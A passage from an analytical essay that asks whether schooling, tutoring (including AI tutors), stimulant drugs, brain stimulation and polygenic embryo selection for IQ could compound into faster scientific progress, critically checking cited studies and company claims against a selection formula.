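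The gains from ordinary schooling last longer. In the law-change studies, the gain was no smaller at 71 than at 18. In the earlier-test studies, it fell from about 2.2 IQ points per year of education at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that longer schooling leads people into more complex jobs, which help maintain their abilities. If so, doing research might preserve some of what a scientist gained from university.

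Brain training tries to strengthen memory or reasoning directly, through repeated exercises. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a six-week online trial with 11,430 people, in which two groups practised different sets of mental tasks and a third looked up answers to obscure questions. People got better at the tasks they practised but not at other tasks, even closely related ones. This is a serious problem for the improvement loop, because getting quicker at a memory game does not help a scientist design better brain training.

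### Tutoring

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom made the most famous claim that teaching could be far better than it is. He reported experiments in which pupils studied a topic for about three weeks, either in a class of about thirty or with a tutor who taught one to three pupils. The tutored pupils scored about two standard deviations higher, so the average tutored pupil outscored 98 percent of those in the ordinary class. Bloom challenged educators to find a way of teaching whole classes that worked as well, which he called the "2 sigma problem".

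Later estimates of tutoring's effect are much lower than Bloom's. Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, cite an analysis of 96 randomised trials with an average effect of about 0.29 standard deviations, roughly a seventh of Bloom's figure. Bloom's experiments were small and closely supervised, and they tested pupils on exactly what they had just learned. Scores on broader tests in ordinary schools are harder to raise.

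The effect shrinks further as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, examined 282 randomised trials and found that the effect in those most like a large American programme judged by standardised tests was a third to a half as large as in the full sample. Kraft told Education Week (2025) that larger programmes tend to assign more pupils to each tutor and give them less time. The American Institute for Boys and Men adds that good tutors may become harder to find, and that big programmes may enrol pupils who need less help. A Nashville programme with nearly 7,000 pupils produced modest gains in reading and none in mathematics, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*.

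AI tutors would remove the shortage of tutors, but the first randomised trials give mixed results. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues reported a trial in which 194 undergraduates in a Harvard physics course each took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The median gain from the AI lesson was more than twice as large, but the trial covered only two lessons, with a test straight after each. The same year, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a trial in which nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without one, but did 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without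 a chatbot.

Neither trial lasted a full school year, so they can't show whether the gains would fade, as those from other programmes have. Loeb and Robinson also warn that technology could remove the personal relationships that keep pupils engaged in tutoring. Even if AI tutors become much better than teachers, most of the improvement will come from the companies that build them. Pupils would benefit, but improving the tutors further wouldn't require those pupils to grow up first.

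### Each child starts again

The main obstacle to compounding is that people don't inherit what their parents have learned. A mathematician's daughter is born knowing no more mathematics than any other child. Her parents may give her a good start at home, but she must still learn to count, then to do algebra, and then the rest of what her mother learned before doing research. A gain from schooling lasts for one career, and teachers must reproduce it in every child.

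Teachers also have more to teach in each 30-year cycle. Jones found that the age at which people start research rose by eight years over the 20th century, or about 2.4 years every 30 years. Just to stop that age from rising, teachers would have to shorten the 25 years between starting school and starting research by about a tenth in every cycle. They would have to improve by more than that for one generation to start sooner than the last, or to know more when it starts.

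### The best case for compounding

Children aren't born with their parents' knowledge, but they benefit from better ways of teaching it. Newton and Leibniz took years to work out calculus in the late 17th century, and an able 17-year-old can now learn its core in a school year, using Leibniz's notation. A good notation or textbook saves time for later pupils, some of whom write better textbooks and so complete one round of an improvement loop.

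Better training for doctoral students could feed back into research in 12 to 17 years, so an educational improvement loop doesn't require waiting for children to grow up. This training would also reach the people most likely to use it in research, but most trials of teaching methods have studied schoolchildren.

So far the return link looks weak. A child who started school at six in 1984, the year of Bloom's challenge, turned 40 in 2018, so a whole cycle of schooling has passed. Researchers who were pupils during that time have run far more and far better trials than Bloom had. They have learned a good deal about which kinds of tutoring work, but mostly they have found that the gains are smaller than he thought. Kraft told The Hechinger Report that he and his colleagues needed to adjust their expectations.

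Wider access to education could raise the ability of researchers. Suppose that only a tenth of children have any chance of a scientific education, for reasons unrelated to ability, and that one in a hundred of them becomes a researcher. If universities chose purely by IQ score, the cutoff would be about 135. Opening the same number of places to every child would raise it to about 146, because universities could take the top one in a thousand of the whole population. Real selection is much looser, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still exceed what an extra year of schooling adds to an adult's score. Adding places as well would produce more researchers, some of whom would study education, medicine or genetics.

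This kind of progress can look like compounding for a long time, because richer and better-educated societies can afford to educate more people. But in the example, opening access to everyone raises the cutoff only once, by 11 points. After that, a country can find more researchers only if its population grows or more people choose research over other work.

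## Drugs and brain stimulation

Better schooling takes decades to produce better scientists, but a drug can act on a working scientist within hours. Electrical stimulation of the brain through the scalp is almost as quick and, unlike an implanted device, needs no surgery. These two routes have the shortest improvement cycle, perhaps 5 to 10 years, most of which would be spent finding and testing the next method. They could also reach every researcher at once, without waiting for older ones to retire. The question is how much they improve people who are already able, trained and awake.

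Many people believe the drugs work. *Beyond attention* cites a global survey in which 14 percent of people said they had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to think better, up from 5 percent in 2015.

### How stimulants act

Nerve cells signal to each other by releasing chemicals into the gap between them, and proteins called transporters end the signal by pumping the chemicals back. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), blocks the transporters for dopamine and, more weakly, those for noradrenaline, so both chemicals stay in the gap longer. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, blocks the dopamine transporter weakly and alters several other brain chemicals. Pharmacologists understand it less well than the other two drugs.

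According to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a review of "smart drugs", too little dopamine makes it hard to concentrate, while too much can cause impulsive behaviour and poor control over one's thinking. A graph of performance against dopamine level therefore looks like an upside-down U, and the effect of a dose depends on the person's starting level.

Suppose that performance peaks at 100 when the dopamine level is 50, and falls by the square of the distance from 50, divided by 25. A person at 30 scores 84 and a person at 50 scores 100. A dose that adds 15 to both levels raises the first person's score to 99 and lowers the second's to 91, so the first now outperforms the second.

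These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the pattern. In 2003 Venkata Mattay and colleagues gave amphetamine to people with different versions of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. The drug made the front of the brain work more efficiently during a memory task in people with the fast enzyme, who presumably started with less dopamine. People with the slow enzyme got worse at the hardest level of the task. The groups were small, and many claims about single genes and thinking have failed to replicate. The broader point has more support. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* reports that students with low baseline performance gained most from stimulants.

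Stimulants may not improve attention directly. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to study how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. They compared thousands of children, some of whom had taken a stimulant, and scanned five adults with and without a dose. The drugs changed networks involved in arousal and reward, but not those usually linked to attention. Kay and colleagues concluded that stimulants make people more alert and make a task seem more worth doing. The drugs also reversed the effects of sleeping less, so a tired scientist might have more to gain than a rested one.

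### Single doses in healthy adults

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo in adults who were not short of sleep. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could average results from different tests.

| Drug | Studies | Average effect | 95 percent interval | Where it helped |
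|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | updating what is held in memory |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | recall, sustained attention, resisting impulses |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | no clear gain |

On the IQ scale, 0.21 would be about three points and 0.12 about two. But these tests measure narrow skills, and the gain probably lasts only until the dose wears off. Some gains on particular skills are also fragile. For example, methylphenidate's effect on resisting impulses was no longer statistically significant when Roberts and colleagues left out any one of four studies.

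Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement and that researchers can probably stop studying it. Their figures don't quite support this, since its average effect is the same as methylphenidate's, with more uncertainty. The true averages for all three drugs may be lower, though, because more than twenty published studies did not report usable figures, and many of those found no effect.

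Caffeine appears to work at least as well as prescription stimulants. *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance* pooled 14 studies of people aged 20 or under and found an average gain of 0.41 standard deviations. The comparison is loose because those studies used different tests and younger people than the stimulant studies, and some of the benefit to regular coffee drinkers may be relief from withdrawal. Researchers have been drinking coffee for centuries, so if prescription stimulants do little more than coffee, most researchers already have the gain.

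The effects are larger in tired people. In sleep-deprived military personnel, caffeine improved complex thinking by 0.54 standard deviations, according to *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*. In an experiment described in *Sleep deprivation*, 400 mg of modafinil reduced the loss of working memory after 36 hours awake. According to the same review, repeated doses may stop working and may make people overconfident, a drawback when checking a proof or a set of data.

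### Harder problems

Laboratory tests of memory and attention are much simpler than doing research. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem. People see 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must pick the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value for their weight is a good start, but it often misses the best answer, so people have to search systematically.

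Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. In random order, they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo. Neither they nor the staff knew which one was given at each session. At each session they tried eight problems twice, with up to four minutes for each attempt.

The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack. Dextroamphetamine had a similar effect, and modafinil had a smaller one that could have been due to chance. But the drugs didn't make people more likely to find the best answer, which they did about half the time, and the value they packed fell slightly. Each move also achieved less. Bowman and colleagues estimated that this loss was equivalent to making the problem 1.5 points harder on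 a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. People's first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing more at random.

The averages hide a result that matters more for scientists. People whose moves were more productive than average on placebo tended to be less productive than average on each drug, and the reverse was true of weaker performers. Bowman and colleagues rule out regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because they randomised the order of the sessions. Random order doesn't remove that tendency, but regression would only bring a lucky performer back to average, not below it. The reversal is therefore harder to dismiss than it looks, although it comes from only forty people.

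Ordinary cognitive tests did not predict whom the drugs would help or harm on the knapsack task. A small gain in recall or attention may therefore be a poor guide to whether a drug helps with a hard problem. The extra effort might also explain why users rate the drugs so highly, since someone who has worked longer and with more enthusiasm can easily believe that the work is better. Jean-Paul Sartre credited Corydrane, a mixture of amphetamine and aspirin sold in France until 1971, with helping him write.

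The best evidence in favour comes from chess. Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 male players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on different days in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017). The players then played twenty 15-minute games against a chess program set to match their strength. All three drugs made them think for longer and lose more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to the results. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, which left 2,876, players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo.

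*Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, compared the gain to the advantage of always playing white, which moves first. But the drugs themselves caused some of the losses on time, so removing those games excludes some of the drugs' worst results, and the remaining games are no longer a randomized comparison. The gain might be real for a player with unlimited time, and scientists usually have more than 15 minutes to work on a problem. Testing that would require games with much longer time limits.

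Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and take an exam on them the next day. The average mark out of 72 was 37.8 for students who took only a placebo, 39.4 for those who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, and 40.9 for those who took it before the exam. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the trial had only about 25 students in each group, and detecting the effect that Roberts and colleagues found would take about 350. The title is therefore too confident, though the trial gives no support to students who expect a large gain.

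### Electrical stimulation

In transcranial direct current stimulation, a battery-powered device passes a current of one or two thousandths of an amp between electrodes on the scalp, usually for about 20 minutes. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire, but it can slightly change how readily they fire. Measurements on cadavers, published in 2018, suggest that about three quarters of the current never gets past the scalp and skull.

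In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of transcranial direct current stimulation in healthy adults, covering every mental ability that at least two research groups had tested. They found no reliable effect on any ability. Critics objected that the analysis combined studies with different electrode positions and included only a few studies of each ability, so it could have missed real effects.

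If stimulation works, studies that report a significant effect should include many with strong evidence and fewer that barely pass the usual threshold. In 2017, Jared Medina and Samuel Cason found no sign of that pattern in the studies they sampled, including those on working memory. A long list of positive studies is therefore weak evidence that stimulation works, though their result doesn't prove that it never does.

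Random noise stimulation uses a current that varies randomly many times a second. One theory is that a little noise helps weak signals reach the level at which a nerve cell fires. In 2013 Albert Snowball, Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues stimulated the front of the brain during five days of arithmetic training. People who received the current learned faster than those given a sham treatment, and the few who returned six months later were still faster at calculation.

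George Zacharopoulos, Cohen Kadosh and colleagues published the most detailed recent trial in 2025. They assigned 72 adults to random noise stimulation at the front of the brain, stimulation further back, or a sham treatment, again during five days of mathematics training. Stimulation at the front improved learning to calculate, but only in people with weaker connections between the front and back regions, who would otherwise have learned less. Stimulation further back gave no such benefit. Each group had 24 people, and the team split them further by brain connections, so the result needs to be tested in a larger trial. The benefit fits the pattern from the drugs, where people who start lower gain more.

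Stimulation can also impair some abilities. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh reported that applying direct current to the back of the brain helped people learn a new set of number symbols but made it harder for them to use the symbols automatically. Stimulation at the front did the opposite. The experiment was small, but if the trade-off is real, a student would have to choose between learning something quickly and using it fluently.

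### Why evolution left the gain behind

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask why, if a simple change would make brains better, people have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and it applies to any enhancement. Natural selection has produced organs that no engineer can match, so a promising pill may have a hidden drawback. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

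One good reason to think we can improve on evolution is that our environment has changed. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have made its owner less likely to survive the winter or raise a child. Today, anyone with enough to eat could easily get the extra calories. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, and caesarean sections have loosened that limit. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that it might now be worth prolonging brain growth in infancy or increasing it before birth. This might be the best case for improving on evolution, but it involves babies, so it would again mean waiting about 30 years for results, which drugs for adults avoid.

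Early humans had to notice predators at the edge of their vision, while a mathematician needs to ignore everything except the page. Bostrom and Sandberg give methylphenidate as an example of a drug that might help adults concentrate. They are warier of drugs that replace sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and people still need its other functions.

Another answer is that people's goals differ from what natural selection favours. Selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and skill at proving theorems seldom does. A change that made someone a better scientist but less interested in having children would tend to disappear from the population, however much that person valued it. Contraception is Bostrom and Sandberg's clearest example of people putting their own goals ahead of reproduction.

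A third answer is that people have tools evolution lacked. For example, a chemist can design a molecule that no series of small, useful mutations would have produced. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer because evolution has often used simple means to achieve results that engineers still cannot.

Answering the challenge removes one reason to expect failure, but it doesn't show that a method works. There is a reasonable answer for using stimulants to improve concentration, yet they didn't improve results on the knapsack problems. The challenge also helps explain the upside-down U. If natural selection has already set most people's dopamine near the best level, a drug that raises it will help mainly those who are tired, ill or unusually low. Some people are much more able than others, so evolution plainly hasn't given everyone the best possible brain. But those differences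 come largely from upbringing and from thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and no one has found a single setting that a pill could change to reproduce them.

### A gain that happens once

If a new drug made every researcher 5 percent more productive, with no side effects, a field that would have made 100 discoveries every 20 years would make 105. Its output would be higher but would not grow any faster. By Jones's calculation, the typical research worker contributed about 70 percent less to productivity growth in the 2000s than in 1900, and that rate of decline would cancel a 5 percent gain in about four years.

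The five extra discoveries might include a better drug. If the next drug would have taken 20 years to find, researchers would now find it in 19, which is real feedback. The feedback continues only if the next drug's gain adds to the first drug's. If every new drug adds another 5 percent and arrives proportionately sooner, the fourteenth would double researchers' original productivity, about 190 years after the first.

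Existing stimulants don't add up in this way, because they mostly act on the same chemicals. Someone already at the optimal level of stimulation will do worse after adding a second drug. Chemists isolated caffeine in 1819, first made amphetamine in 1887 and methylphenidate in 1944, and developed modafinil in the 1970s. Many of these chemists must have used caffeine while they worked, but none of the later drugs is clearly better than caffeine for a healthy, rested person.

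To start an improvement loop, a drug would have to improve difficult, open-ended thinking in people who are already good at it, since they would be the ones looking for the next drug. It would also have to leave room for the next drug to improve thinking further. A drug that changed how many connections the brain can form, or how quickly it forms them, might do this better than one that adjusts a chemical already near its best level. Editing genes in adult brains would be another approach.

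The closest existing example may be a drug that makes adults' learning more like children's. In 2013 Judit Gervain and colleagues reported that men who took valproate, an epilepsy drug, got better at naming musical notes by ear than men who took a placebo. Adults almost never acquire that skill. The trial was very small, valproate has serious side effects, and naming notes is very different from learning genetics. But a safe drug that did the same for mathematics could shorten the training that now delays a scientist's first discoveries. This would save time only once, unless the faster learners went on to find a better drug.

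## Choosing among embryos

Any gain from choosing an embryo would last for life, unlike the gain from a stimulant. Couples who have IVF often have several embryos and must decide which one to transfer to the womb first. Clinics usually start with the one that looks healthiest under a microscope. A few companies now also offer to rank the embryos by predicted IQ, which makes this the only genetic route to enhancement that parents can already buy.

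### From eggs to a ranking

A woman having IVF takes hormones for about ten days so that many eggs ripen at once, and a doctor collects them with a needle. An embryologist fertilises the eggs and grows the embryos for five to seven days, and many stop developing in that time. Each surviving embryo has a hundred or more cells. The embryologist takes about five from its outer layer, which would become the placenta, then freezes the embryo and sends the cells to a laboratory.

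Five cells contain very little DNA, so the laboratory copies it many times before reading it, and the copying leaves gaps and errors. Reading the parents' DNA helps fill the gaps, because an embryo inherits its chromosomes in long stretches that match one parent or the other.

The next step is to calculate a polygenic score. Researchers build the score from a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people at millions of points where people commonly differ. At one point, people might have either an A or a G, and each G might go with an IQ 0.05 points higher on average. An embryo with two Gs would then get 0.1 points more than an embryo with none. A computer repeats this for every point and adds up the results. Bigger studies detect more of these tiny effects. When one team increased its sample from about 270,000 people to more than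 430,000, it could link 608 common variants to cognitive ability, up from 385.

The parents see the scores and choose an embryo, which the clinic thaws and transfers. Nobody has altered any genes, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that Kian Sadeghi founded in 2021, sells predictions of an embryo's IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk. One patient, whose main aim was a healthy child, paid it about $10,000 (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*). Herasight also screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Orchid reads an embryo's whole genome but denies that it screens for intelligence, according to a geneticist's opinion piece in Truthout, *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*.

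### The selection formula

Siblings differ genetically because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA to each child. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that genetic variance between siblings is half that in the population. Parents choosing among their embryos can only choose within this narrower range, however much data went into the polygenic score.

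The average gain from picking the embryo with the highest score is

expected gain = m(n) × r × s.

Here m(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The within-family correlation, r, measures how closely differences in score between siblings match differences in their IQ. The standard deviation of IQ among siblings is s. If the variance of IQ among siblings is half that of the population, s is 15 divided by the square root of 2, or about 10.6 points.

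Multiplying r by s gives the spread of the predictions in IQ points. If r were 1, the score would predict each sibling's IQ exactly, so the predictions would be as spread out as the IQs themselves. If r were 0, the score would have no predictive value, and the gain would be zero for any number of embryos.

Going from five embryos to ten increases the gain by only a third, whereas doubling r doubles it. Extra embryos add little because a bell curve has few extreme values, so they rarely beat the best one so far.

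### Fourteen points, or seven

In September 2026 Nucleus launched a set of models called Vitruvian, and Sadeghi said its intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to the website Freedom Bunker, the company's white paper gives an expected gap of 14.3 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, or 10.8 with five. Freedom Bunker also reports that the score explains about 19 percent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) gives the same figures of 14.3 points and 19 percent, and explains the gap in the same way.

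The formula reproduces these numbers. The square root of 0.19 is about 0.44, and multiplying it by 10.6 gives a score spread of about 4.6 points. The highest of ten embryos is then 1.54 × 4.6, or about 7 points, above the average, and the lowest is about 7 points below it, so the gap is about 14 points. With five embryos, the gain is about 5 points and the gap about 11.

Without the score, a clinic would pick an embryo with no regard to IQ, and the child's expected IQ would be the family's average. The gain from using the score is therefore about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five, and the white paper itself gives those figures, according to Freedom Bunker. The advertised number is twice as large because it compares the best embryo with the worst, which the couple was unlikely to end up with anyway.

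An average gain is also a poor guide to what one family will get. With a correlation of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time. Among ten embryos, the lowest-scoring would have a higher IQ than the highest-scoring about 15 percent of the time. A child from the highest-scoring of ten would still have about a one in four chance of an IQ below the average the couple could have expected without selection.

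In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in the journal Cell that choosing the best embryo would give an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five usable embryos and about 3 with ten, much less than Nucleus's 5 and 7. Both estimates compare the best embryo with an average one, so the choice of comparison explains none of the difference. A gain of 2.5 points with five embryos implies a score spread of only about 2.1 points, less than half of what Nucleus now claims. The best scores available to Karavani's team explained only about 5 percent of the variance in test results among unrelated people.

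Scores have improved since then because geneticists have more data and combine results from several related traits. Some of the increase comes from a change in what companies count. Nucleus, for example, adjusts its 19 percent figure for the unreliability of the test it used to check the score.

Karavani's team also studied 28 large families whose children had grown up. In most of them, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest, although height is easier to predict than IQ.

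### Checking the scores on siblings

The best published evidence on a commercial score comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), by researchers at Herasight. They built their score mainly from UK Biobank, a British research database with DNA and health records from about half a million volunteers. They left out the siblings in the database so they could test the score on them, and also tested it on American children aged 9 and 10.

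Among unrelated British volunteers, people whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher did 0.406 standard deviations better on the test. Within 4,642 pairs of siblings, the difference was 0.355, about 12 percent smaller. Within 736 pairs of American siblings, it was 0.363, compared with 0.380 in the analysis that ignored family ties.

The sibling figure matters because a score can predict well among unrelated people for reasons that are useless for choosing an embryo. Parents with many variants linked to doing well in school may also read more to their children, so their children get both the variants and the reading. Siblings share a home, so comparing them removes most of this effect. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* says that mixing genetic and home effects does little harm for most other purposes, and singles out embryo selection as the case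 where within-family prediction would be relevant. The sibling comparison also answers the objection in the Truthout article that educated parents would probably have had an educated child anyway, which is a good criticism of a score tested only on unrelated people.

The British test is the weakest part of this evidence. It has 13 verbal and numerical questions and takes a few minutes. When the same people took it twice, their results correlated at only about 0.61. A person's result on such a test depends partly on luck, which genes can't predict, so the genetic score must correlate more strongly with ability than with the test result. Herasight's researchers corrected for this by dividing the sibling figure by the square root of 0.61, which raised it from 0.355 to 0.456. The average of the corrected figure and the American result was 0.448.

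In the formula, Herasight's 0.448 gives a gain of 7.3 points with ten embryos and 5.5 with five, almost the same as Nucleus's. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because both companies used the same database and the same short test. Without the correction, the gain with ten embryos would be 5.8 points for Herasight and, if Nucleus used the same reliability, about 5.5 for Nucleus.

The correction is valid if the unreliable part of the test score is pure chance and the reliable part is general ability. But the reliable part could also include skill at short verbal puzzles. The Herasight researchers checked for this by combining results from several different tests in both groups, and got sibling figures of about 0.44 each time. That makes a serious error from this source unlikely, though the American children were too young to show their adult abilities.

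A more awkward problem is that nobody outside the company can check the score itself. The journal published the paper without the full method because the company sells the score, and one of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper over this omission. The editor accepted in a note that other researchers could not independently verify how much variance the score predicts. The company's team repeated the analysis with a score built from published results and reported that the general pattern held.

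Independent estimates are lower. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, found that the best scores explain up to 11 percent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, compared with 16.4 percent for Herasight's score on the British test. Herasight's researchers acknowledge that Lin's team also found a larger loss of predictive strength between siblings than Herasight did. If a score explains 11 percent of the variance in the population and loses 12 percent of its strength between siblings, choosing among ten embryos would give a gain of about 4.7 IQ points. If it lost 40 percent, the gain would be about 3.2 points, close to the 2019 estimate.

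Gusev goes further in The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*. He cites a study of 813 traits in UK Biobank in which the average polygenic score explained only 1.6 percent of the variance, while age, sex and ancestry explained 7.5 percent. This is a weak argument against IQ scores, since the ones companies now use do about ten times better than that average. His stronger argument is that, however large the studies become, a score cannot explain more of the difference between siblings than its variants cause.

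### What reduces the gain in practice

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but many embryos don't. Suppose each has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the clinic transfers them one at a time, starting with the highest score, until one succeeds. With ten embryos, the average gain falls from about 7 points to about 5, because the couple often has to use its second or third choice. With five, it falls from about 5 points to 3, and about one couple in 32 has no baby at all. Older women, who make up a large share of IVF patients, often have only one or two usable embryos, which leaves little or no choice.

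Couples may also prefer an embryo other than the one with the highest IQ score. The embryo with the best chance of implanting might have a mediocre score, and a couple who had struggled for years to conceive would probably still choose it. Parents also care about disease, and Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how two testing companies, Genomic Prediction and Herasight, combine the risks of many diseases into an overall measure of health. If a couple gave equal weight to such a measure and to IQ, and the two were unrelated, the gain in IQ would fall by about 30 percent, from 7 points to 5.

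Ancestry makes a larger difference. A score predicts best in populations like the one it came from, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains, and most of the people in these studies have European ancestry. The variants in a score are often useful for prediction only because people tend to inherit them along with nearby variants that affect the brain, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations. Herasight's score kept about 89 percent of its strength among Hispanic American children, 66 percent among African American children and 59 percent among East Asian American children, though the last figure came from only 136 children and is very uncertain. If the same ratios hold between siblings, a gain of 7 points for a family of European ancestry would be between 4 and 5 for an African American family.

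Variants that raise test scores might also raise the risk of something harmful. Earlier genetic studies linked high cognitive scores to autism and anorexia. Herasight's researchers checked 20 psychological traits in the American children for such links, and the results were mostly favorable. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD, fewer psychotic-like symptoms and slightly fewer autistic traits. But at ages 9 and 10, most cases of anorexia, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia have not yet appeared. The team also compared British siblings for 19 common diseases. Higher scores mostly went with slightly lower risks, especially for high blood pressure, but several diseases had too few cases to tell.

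Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if a change is beneficial, evolution has not already produced it. This question is less worrying for embryo selection than for drugs, because ordinary reproduction already produces children with these combinations of variants, and many healthy people have scores as high as the best of ten embryos. It would be more worrying if someone pushed scores far beyond today's range.

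### The regulator's question and the doctors' question

About a week before the Vitruvian launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately pick the smartest embryo. According to Freedom Bunker, the division found that the company had not proved it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the division also found the company had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal. The division can only recommend changes, and its decision came before the company announced the new score.

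The division and the company could both be right about the numbers. Selecting embryos with a score that has a correlation of 0.44 produces a gain on average, but it often misses the embryo that would become the smartest child. Advertising that promises the smartest child therefore promises too much, even if the company's figure for the average gain is right.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for American fertility doctors, took a stricter line in December 2025, when its ethics and practice committees called polygenic embryo screening unproven and concluded that it "should not be used clinically at this time". A recent review, *Foretelling the Future*, also describes such screening as experimental, with most evidence coming from models rather than babies. In another recent work, a study of breast cancer scores titled *A context-specific evaluation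 of polygenic embryo screening*, a couple's embryos usually differed only modestly, and the researchers could not say whether choosing between them would change a child's health.

The children whose parents chose them as embryos partly for IQ are still infants or toddlers, and they will be too young for a useful intelligence test for several more years. Detecting a 5-point gain reliably would also take hundreds of children and a fair comparison group, since parents who pay for IQ predictions differ from other parents. For now, comparisons between adult siblings are the best substitute, and they support a gain of a few points more strongly than any particular number.

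### Larger batches and better scores

Bostrom and Carl Shulman calculated in 2014 how the gain would grow if scientists could predict IQ from DNA much better than they could then. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which follows if inherited variants with simple additive effects account for half of the variance in IQ and the score captures them all. The table compares their results with the gain the formula gives at the accuracy Nucleus claims.

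| Embryos to choose from | Gain in IQ points, Shulman and Bostrom | Gain in IQ points, Nucleus's claimed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain from selection. Ordinary IVF cannot supply even a hundred, because a woman usually produces between ten and twenty eggs in a cycle and many of them never become usable embryos. Getting many more than ten embryos would require making eggs in the laboratory.

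Better scores would also increase the gain only modestly. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62 percent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If so, a perfect score built from common variants would explain about 31 percent of the variance between siblings, and the gain with ten embryos would rise from about 7 IQ points to 9. Recent whole-genome studies suggest that common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40 percent of the variation in cognitive ability, and a score that captured the full 40 percent would allow a gain of about 10 points.

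Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection on its own might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. They thought large effects could accumulate over several generations, or sooner if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Twelve years into that period, selecting among ten embryos gives a little over half the gain they calculated, if the companies' figures are right.

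### The effect on the number of very able people

As in Yudkowsky's hypothetical generation, a higher average would matter most at the top of the scale. On a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If everyone had been the best of ten embryos and the mean had risen to 107, a score of 145 would be 2.53 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3, and about one person in 177 would score higher, four times as many. The share scoring above 130 would rise less than threefold, from 2.3 percent to 6.3 percent.

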